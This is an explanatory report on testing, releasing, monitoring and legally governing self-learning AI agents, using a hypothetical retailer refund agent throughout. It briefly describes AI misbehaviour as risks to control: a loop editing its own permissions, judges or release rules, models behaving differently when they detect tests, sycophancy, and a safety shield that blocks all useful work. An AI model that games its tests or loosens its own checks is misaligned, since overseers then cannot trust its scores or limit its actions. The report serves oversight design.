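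With SAGE, updates broke at most 5.1% of previously solved tasks, and final scores were 8.7 points higher on average. Comparing tasks one by one, without the statistical test, accounted for 6.2 of those points. A company that can't collect thousands of cases can still list every ticket that the current version gets right and the candidate gets wrong, and have someone read the list.

### Used test cases and friendly judges

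A test becomes less reliable each time the loop uses it. Suppose 20 candidates are exactly as good as the current version, but each gets a different result from the current version on 4% of tickets. If the retailer tests them on the same 200 tickets, the top scorer will look roughly 2.5 percentage points better than the current version through luck alone.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small models that revised their own prompts, using the same 40 test problems in every round. In one setting where no large improvement was available, a rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of those changes failed to help. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

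The same paper's remedy is an e-process, the betting game from drift monitoring. The bettor starts with $1, which grows by half each time the candidate wins a task that the incumbent fails and halves each time the reverse happens. The system accepts the change when the bettor has $20. Eight straight wins are enough, but five wins and three losses leave 95 cents. With this rule, the agents accepted fewer than one change per run. The test used models with at most 3 billion parameters and only three runs per model, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger agents.

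This protection applies to each candidate separately. At a 5% error rate, 100 useless candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. Lonkar therefore gives candidate number j a share of the 5% proportional to 1/j². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.645, so the total risk stays at 5% however many candidates there are, but later candidates need more cases to be accepted.

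Strict gates can be too slow to use. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents a coding agent from JPMorgan Chase with a fixed error budget and an audit record for every decision. But the live experiments left out the statistical gate on harness changes because it took too long to run, so the results don't show whether that gate would have accepted the right changes.

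Lonkar's sequence avoids reusing test cases by drawing new ones for every candidate. If engineers read the tickets that a candidate failed and fix those mistakes, the same tickets can't serve as a fresh test of the corrected version. The retailer can move them into its development set and draw new ones.

Fresh cases don't help if the judge overrates the candidate. An update might make the agent's messages more reassuring, and the judge might reward this even when the refund is wrong. Lonkar's answer is to score a separate sample twice, once with the judge and once with a more trusted method such as human review. This gives an upper limit U on how much the judge exaggerates the candidate's advantage. The test then uses

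d̄ − h − U

as the lowest plausible value of the true advantage. In the simulation, harmful candidates were 10 points worse than the incumbent, but the judge overrated them by 25, so they looked 15 points better. Without the correction, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. With it, the gate accepted none. The correction failed completely when its sample wasn't representative. In a version where that sample showed a bias of 5 points instead of 25, the gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

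The correction also requires a very large number of cases. In Lonkar's planning example, which has three tests and a 10-point gap between the candidate's true result and the pass mark, the first candidate needs 16,913 test cases and 67,651 double-scored ones for each test. That total of 84,564 is more than eight weeks of the retailer's tickets, and it rises to 231,929 for the hundredth candidate. It takes much less work to let code check whatever it can, such as the refund amount against the order database, and use a judge only for the rest.

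Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, as Gong and colleagues point out, so good test scores don't guarantee equally good behaviour in real work.

### Why the reference must stay fixed

Suppose the retailer compares each candidate update only with the version before it and allows the score on identity checks to drop by two percentage points. Ten updates in a row could then pass while the agent's score falls from, say, 95% to 75%.

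Lonkar's sequence prevents this by comparing each update's protected abilities with those of a reference version that stays fixed when the incumbent changes. If the reference scores 95% and the margin is two points, the tenth update has to meet the same 93% minimum as the first. For the stated goal, the sequence compares the update with the incumbent, since an update should improve on what customers have now.

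No reference lasts forever. A supplier may withdraw its model, or the product may change too much. Replacing it requires a "bridge test", in which the new reference must be non-inferior to the old one on fresh cases. If ε is the current margin and ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the losses that each bridge test tolerates, an approved version can be worse than the original reference by at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

With a two-point margin and two replacements that allow one point each, the limit is four points. The retailer can decide in advance whether that total is acceptable.

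The sum holds only if the ability and the mix of cases stay the same. If the return period falls from 60 days to 30, a reference with the old policy in its instructions will do badly on new tickets, and weak candidates will look good by comparison. The retailer should give the reference the new policy before using it again, and run any bridge test while the old model is still available.

### The canary

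Tests before release can't reproduce everything that happens in live use. Lonkar suggests limiting which customers a canary serves, which tools it can use, and its share of requests, number of tool calls, running time and budget. For the refund agent, this could mean 5% of tickets for a week, refunds of at most $100, and no changes to accounts. The team can start riskier actions in a shadow run or require staff approval for them.

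If the retailer gets 10,000 tickets a week, such a canary handles 500. At a normal failure rate of 3%, the retailer should expect about 15 failures. A rise to 30 would stand out, but a rise to 20 could easily be chance. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 tickets has only a 39% chance of appearing in the canary. A canary this small is therefore more useful for limiting damage than for proving quality, so it can't replace the earlier tests.

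The retailer should decide beforehand what will stop the canary and who has the authority to stop it. One disclosed address might be enough to stop it, whereas a rise in complaints needs a statistical test that stays valid when checked every hour. Customer satisfaction shouldn't be the only criterion, since users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. The candidate also mustn't learn during the canary, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the tests.

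Riskier updates need more caution, so Lonkar sorts changes into risk tiers before testing. A new greeting could get a short canary release, while a change that affects payments could need a longer one and a manager's approval. Setting the tier first keeps people from relaxing the rules for an update they like.

### Testing first or rolling back later

A company might hope to skip slow tests by releasing every update and reversing the bad ones. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with testing before release, using a simulated two-armed robot learning to put a peg in a hole. The researchers ran each approach four times, with 13 training rounds per run. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights.

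The first approach released every update. The second tested the updated version and the current version on 30 fresh attempts each, and released the update if its average reward was no more than 10% lower than the current version's. The third released every update but restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Approach | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward after damage | Mistaken interventions |
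|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | None | 14.5% | None |
| Test before release | 12 of 12 | About zero | Rejected 22.5% of undamaged candidates |
| Roll back after a drop | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | None |

The test's rejection of all 12 damaged candidates is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose enough damage to exceed the test's limit. The 22.5% rejection rate for undamaged candidates is more informative because it indicates how often a cautious test blocks sound updates, though some of those rejected may have been worse than the incumbent anyway. That rate varied widely, from zero in two runs to 40% and 50% in the others.

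The rollback rule caught all three damaged versions in each of three runs, but none in the fourth. In that run, reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all below the rule's 15% limit. In a follow-up with different amounts of damage, the rule again never responded to losses below its limit. A similar rule for the refund agent could leave a 10% loss in place for months.

Even when rollback worked, it may not have helped much. Performance recovered in about one round both with rollback and with no protection, because further training repaired the damage in the unprotected case. An agent that has learned from its own bad refunds might not recover so easily. Testing an update before release has a clearer advantage because it stops a bad version before anyone encounters it. Rollback is still necessary for faults that appear only in live use.

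### What the loop may not change

A release test protects the company only if the loop can't change the test. The same is true of several other bounds:

| Bound | In the refund agent | What could go wrong if the loop could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which tools and customer records it can use | The agent gives itself access to more accounts |
| Spending limits | $100 per refund and $20,000 a day | One bad lesson causes unlimited losses |
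| Judge and test cases | The rubric, the judge model and the human scores | Scores rise while the work stays the same |
| Logs | Tool calls, payments and the lessons loaded | Nobody can trace a harmful lesson |
| Release rule | Margins, error budget and canary limits | Every later update faces a weaker test |

Software outside the agent, such as the payment system, has to enforce these bounds. If the agent makes 2,000 refunds a week at $60 each, it pays out about $17,000 a day. A daily limit of $20,000 leaves some room for busy days, but if the agent started making 3,200 refunds a week, it would reach the limit on the first day.

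The release rule needs the most protection because a change to it affects every later update. The loop can also influence a bound without direct access to it. Gong and colleagues warn that revising a judge with outputs it previously selected can reinforce its blind spots. The people who maintain the judge should therefore revise it with independently scored tickets.

A strict bound can also do harm. Qin and colleagues also built a safety shield for their robots, which prevented 98% to 100% of violations on five of six tasks. It did so by replacing most of the robots' actions with a command to stay still, and no robot completed a task while the shield was on. Without the shield, robots succeeded on only one of the six tasks, and only 2% of the time. A refund agent that refuses every request would never exceed a spending limit either, so any test of a safety rule should also measure how much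 useful work still gets done.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) proposes letting a system make its own policy stricter but requiring a person to approve any loosening. Under this rule, a retailer's agent could become steadily less helpful without anyone approving the change.

Soni's evidence is thin. The self-improvement checks cover a simplified model with 72 possible inputs, and Soni wrote and graded all the tests. In the one self-improvement experiment with a real model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, but the paper doesn't give the number of test questions. The paper's best idea, which doesn't depend on these results, is to give the gate deliberately broken candidates and confirm that it rejects them. The retailer could submit one version that refunds the whole order for a single damaged item, another that skips the identity check, and a third that refuses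 everybody. If any of them passes, the gate needs repair before the retailer uses it on a real update.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm may be false, so the first steps should be quick and easy to reverse. The least disruptive is to pause learning, which lets the agent keep working but stops it from learning from a week of faulty tickets. Engineers should then save the current version, its memory and the logs, because later repairs may destroy evidence.

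The next step is to narrow the agent's permissions to fit the problem. If refunds look wrong, staff can approve each one while the agent continues to answer questions about deliveries. This limits the harm while engineers find out whether the agent caused the problem. If the judge has changed, restoring an old agent won't help. If the order lookup has started giving prices in cents, the old version will make the same mistake. Engineers can quickly replay recent tickets with both versions to see whether a rollback would help.

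To undo an update, the company has to restore everything that belonged to the earlier version, because an old prompt combined with new memory is a version that nobody has tested. Lonkar lists the prior configuration, information about the memory format, tool and interface versions, feature switches, the rules for routing requests, and any steps needed to convert data back. The company should practise the full rollback before an emergency.

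Memory is the hardest part to restore. Last month's copy excludes the harmful lesson, but it also lacks every useful lesson since then. Deleting only the harmful one leaves behind whatever the agent derived from it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared several repairs on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support:

| Repair | Correct answer restored | Fault returned afterwards | Sound memories kept |
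|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had loaded | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Trace what depended on the bad memory and redo those steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Trace in the same way but redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% |

The third column is the share of repaired cases that failed again when the agent got the same request. Redoing nearly every step took about four times as many model calls as the targeted repair (24.0 against 5.7), but the fault returned much less often. The extra calls are worth making when a mistake could cost customers money. All these repairs started with a correct diagnosis of the bad memory, which a real company would first have to make.

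Tracing works only if the agent recorded which memories each action and each new note relied on. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recommends withdrawing everything derived from a bad memory before starting repairs. With complete records, this cut the agent's exposure to invalid memories to zero, compared with 69.8% to 94.3% in systems that didn't trace derived material. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that a rollback covers only the derived material that engineers have found. A summary or trained weights may still contain the lesson after engineers delete every visible copy.

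With the agent stable again, engineers can look for the cause. Gong and colleagues suggest comparing successive saved versions under one fixed judge once engineers have ruled out judge drift. On a five-hour cycle, a week produces about 34 versions. If the fault persisted after it appeared, engineers can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeat until they find the update that introduced it, which takes at most six tests. They may also discover that the fault began before the alarm and that no earlier test checked for it.

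### Repairing what rollback can't reach

Restoring an agent to an earlier version doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A mistaken refund usually fails the second and third conditions, because the agent has no authority to take money back from the customer's bank account and the customer may already have spent it.

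Restoring a database, like restoring a file, can erase other people's later work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, deleting a table that an agent had created also erased a row that another user had since added. The retailer should correct the affected orders one by one, because restoring last night's copy of the order database would erase today's orders.

The restored agent may also repeat old actions or regain permissions that staff have since withdrawn. For example, if its state was saved just before it paid a refund, it may have no record of the payment and may pay again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes both failures and found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any form of rollback. To prevent duplicate payments, the payment system can give each refund a unique number and reject any number it has already processed. The agent's permissions should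 always come from the current access list, not the saved copy.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several newer recovery systems, including the snapshot system Planarian, and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. Staff at the retailer would have to compare the agent's records with those of the bank, the courier and the email provider. If each payment and message is linked to the lessons the agent had loaded, staff can start with the tickets that used the bad lesson.

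The right repair depends on who bears the loss. The retailer can write off most overpaid refunds, since asking customers to return the money might cost more than it recovers. It should find the customers whom the agent wrongly refused and pay them without waiting for a complaint. If the agent sent a customer's address to the wrong person, payment can't undo the disclosure, and the retailer needs to warn that customer quickly.

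Learning can resume once engineers have removed the affected tickets from the training data and added a release test for the failure. The first candidate after that should go through the full sequence, including the canary. Engineers should keep running the new test on later versions, because a lesson they missed in the repair could cause the failure again.

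## What do laws and standards require of systems that keep learning?

For some uses, such as medical software, the law requires an approval or a formal assessment before release, so passing a company's own release tests isn't enough. That approval covers the version somebody examined, but a learning system keeps producing new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took 149 days to authorise one heart-scan program and a plan for changing it. In that time, a learning loop as fast as Cursor's would produce about 715 versions.

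Learning would nearly stop if regulators reviewed every version of a system, but if they reviewed only the first, the system could turn into something nobody had assessed. The European Union and the FDA both let developers describe planned changes in advance, so that the original assessment covers them. US bank supervisors let banks decide which versions to review, and their current guidance excludes agents.

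### The EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people for loans or jobs, and some AI in products such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. For lending and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does this assessment itself.

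The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A system in use by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, so a learning system could lose its exemption through an update.

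Once the duties apply, Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 adds that changes aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

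Suppose a software company sells a bank an agent that assesses loan applications. The rules would probably work like this:

| Change to the loan agent | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on repayment records, within limits documented at the start | No |
| An unplanned new layout for its reports | No, if compliance and purpose stay the same |
| An unplanned new data source that makes it too inaccurate for some applicants | Yes, because it affects compliance |
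| Using it to screen job applicants | Yes, because its purpose has changed |

The rule is harder to apply to an agent that writes its own lessons, because nobody can list those lessons in advance. The Act doesn't specify how precise the description must be, but accepting one that said only "the agent will improve itself" would make the rule meaningless. A provider could reasonably document which subjects the lessons may cover, which tests each lesson must pass and what the agent may never change.

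Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This kind of feedback loop can arise in lending. Suppose 1,000 freelancers apply for loans and 900 of them would repay, but the agent approves only 50. The bank then has at most 50 repayment records, and no evidence about the 850 or more good borrowers it refused. Approving a few borderline applicants would provide some evidence, but a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank.

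Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. In a recital, the European Union cites the risks from systems that continue to "learn" as one reason for this monitoring. Providers must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a loan agent that gradually became discriminatory could cause a reportable incident without breaking down.

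### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA calls its solution a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, a plan should have three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and release.
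3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The agency reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release changes that follow the plan without applying again. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will a planned change made by a different method, for example after missing a pass mark. The guidance isn't binding, but Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022. Selling a device that departs from its authorised plan can lead to seizure or an injunction.

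The heart-scan program is Caption Health's software for estimating ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes four permitted kinds of change: training on more data, adding new ultrasound views, optimising how the software runs the algorithm, and making it faster. Every new version must pass tests against experts' readings. The main measure is the root mean square deviation:

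RMSD = √(average of (software's estimate − expert's estimate)²)

If the software is wrong by 4 percentage points on one patient and 10 on another, the RMSD is √((16 + 100) / 2) ≈ 7.6. The plan's limit is 9.2 for estimates that combine several views. The existing version's RMSD was 7.21 on scans from 186 patients, so an update could be noticeably less accurate and still meet that limit. The published criteria are only part of the plan, and the rest of the plan may prevent this.

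To prevent overuse of test sets, the plan also sets a minimum share of new data for each set and limits how often Caption Health can use the same set for the same purpose. The public summary omits both numbers. The company tells customers about each update and asks them to install it, because it intends to have only one version in use in the United States.

Caption Health trains each version of this software and locks it before release, so it doesn't learn while hospitals use it. The plan is therefore evidence that the FDA will authorise a series of tested updates, but not that it will authorise a system that changes itself. The FDA's guidance also covers automatic updates, which it calls "continuous learning", but the agency promises only to consider plans that include them and suggests setting clear boundaries on what may change. It also recommends a small number of specific, testable changes,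 which must generally keep the device within its intended use. An agent that can write lessons without restriction would fit this guidance badly.

The law partly guards against a slow decline across a whole class of devices. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA cleared, as it was before any changes under the plan. They can also use a modified version for the comparison once the FDA has cleared it separately.

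In June 2026, the Federal Register order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices* (2026) added requirements for Caption Health's type of software to federal regulations, more than three years after the FDA authorised the software. Manufacturers must document planned changes, assess their risks and give users a version history. But most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use change plans from 2023 to 2025, according to research by Dabek and colleagues reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

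### What US bank supervisors ask for

Banks have long used statistical models to set prices and predict losses, and supervisors have published guidance on managing the risks since at least 1997. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued together on 17 April. It recommends testing a model before first use, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. How often a bank should retest a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes, so each bank decides when an update needs new approval.

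A footnote in the guidance for US banks excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to choose suitable controls for them themselves. If a bank's loan agent calls an ordinary statistical credit-scoring model, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that decides how to use the score.

The guidance is weak even where it applies. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three agencies, announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

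### What NIST found about monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mapped the practical problems of monitoring AI after release. For its report NIST AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring. The refund examples here are additions:

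| Category | What it checks | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Whether refunds match the order database |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Whether the order lookup responds in time |
| Human factors | Quality and clarity for the people involved | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Whether false claims get past the checks |
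| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and policies | Whether it respects legal return periods |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups get fewer valid refunds |

Detecting drift was one of the main problems in the functionality category. Companies often lack an agreed baseline, a threshold for acting, or correct answers to compare with. Those answers may arrive late, cost too much or never exist. One participant also asked how to monitor drift when the results quickly lead to changes in the system, as they do in a self-learning agent.

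Logging is difficult because the record of one task may be split between several systems. An engineer may have a refund agent's reasoning, for example, but not the tool response that caused its mistake. When many agents work together, communication delays also make it impossible to capture what they are all doing at the same instant.

NIST AI 800-4 records these problems but sets no requirements, so a company can't pass or fail it. A company can use the report's six categories to look for gaps in its own monitoring. The report can't show how common each problem is, because it is based on what participants and papers mentioned.

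### When one company supplies the model and another runs the agent

Monitoring duties are harder to assign when several companies contribute to one agent. For a loan agent in the EU, the AI Act would divide the main duties as follows:

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the general-purpose model | Model supplier | Keep the documentation current and share it with companies that build on the model. For the most capable models, also track and report serious incidents |
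| Builds and sells the loan agent | Provider | Assess the agent, monitor it throughout its use, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment when necessary |
| Uses the agent to assess applicants | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, watch how it works, and keep logs under its control for at least six months unless other law differs |

If the bank sees a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the agent. If it builds the agent for its own use, it has both the provider's and the deployer's duties. It also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk agent it bought. Learning could count as such a modification if the bank turns on memory that the original assessment didn't cover and what the agent learns affects its compliance.

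Training a rented model's weights doesn't usually make a company its legal provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used for the original training, far more than a production training loop would normally need. The company could still become the provider of a high-risk agent, because that status depends on the agent's purpose and on what the change does.

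Each company also has only part of the information needed for monitoring. Rao and colleagues found that model developers may not know how people use their models unless customers tell them, while customers can't see inside the models. Personal data, trade secrets and promises of confidentiality can prevent companies from sharing logs. The report leaves open the question of who should do the monitoring.

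The Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. The loan agent's provider should ask for notice before any change to the model, continued access to the old version while it tests the new one, and a named contact for incidents. A change without notice could leave the agent different from the version the provider assessed, so the provider should also run its own checks for changes.

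### Customer conversations as training data

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) intact, apart from exceptions in two articles. A retailer therefore needs a legal basis for training on conversations even when its agent isn't high-risk.

Training on a refund conversation counts as a further purpose beyond handling the refund, so the retailer must tell customers about it and have their consent or another valid legal ground. That ground may be "legitimate interests", which requires the retailer to weigh its need against the effect on customers and let them object. Health information has stronger protection, so training on a ticket about a hearing aid may require explicit consent. Replacing names with placeholders reduces the risk, but a ticket is still personal data if the retailer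 can work out who wrote it.

A software company that runs the agent for the retailer normally handles the conversations only on the retailer's instructions. If it uses the conversations to improve a product for its other clients, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

Customers can also ask a company to delete their data, for example after withdrawing consent. The company normally has a month to respond. It may have to keep the payment record for its accounts, but that doesn't justify keeping the conversation for training. If the agent stored a note about the customer, the company has to delete that note and anything derived from it, which is another reason to record where each note came from.

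Removing data from the weights is much harder. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that companies can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They have to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If they can't, a request for deletion may extend to the model itself.

The surest remedy is to delete the ticket and retrain from weights that were never trained on it. A retailer that retrains from the supplier's original weights every month can do this with its next scheduled version. But if each update starts from the previous one, anything the model learned from the ticket can pass into every later version. A filter may stop the agent from repeating a customer's address, but the address could still be in the weights.

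This conflicts with some of the safeguards a learning agent needs. Old versions kept for rollback, frozen reference models and stored test tickets may all contain data that the newest version no longer has. The retailer should limit how long it keeps each of these and include them in its deletion process. It should also keep facts about individual customers in separate records that staff can erase, and train the weights only on general procedures.

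US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. The Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users, and a 2021 settlement required the company to delete models and algorithms it had developed with their photos. A retailer that changes its privacy terms without clearly telling customers, then trains on their old conversations, could face a similar complaint.

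### What this means for the refund agent

Ordinary refunds aren't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer can release a new lesson about damaged lamps without a new legal assessment. It does have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Customers also keep their right to a refund under consumer law, whatever the agent has learned. Data protection law will probably restrict this agent's learning more than the AI Act does.

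That would change if the retailer let the same agent decide which customers may pay for a $2,000 sofa in instalments. Assessing whether a person can repay credit is a high-risk use, and the retailer would become the provider because it gave the system this new purpose. From December 2027 it would need a conformity assessment, a monitoring plan and documented limits on what the agent may learn. The retailer could use a separate agent for credit, with its own memory and release process, so that these duties don't extend to every refund.
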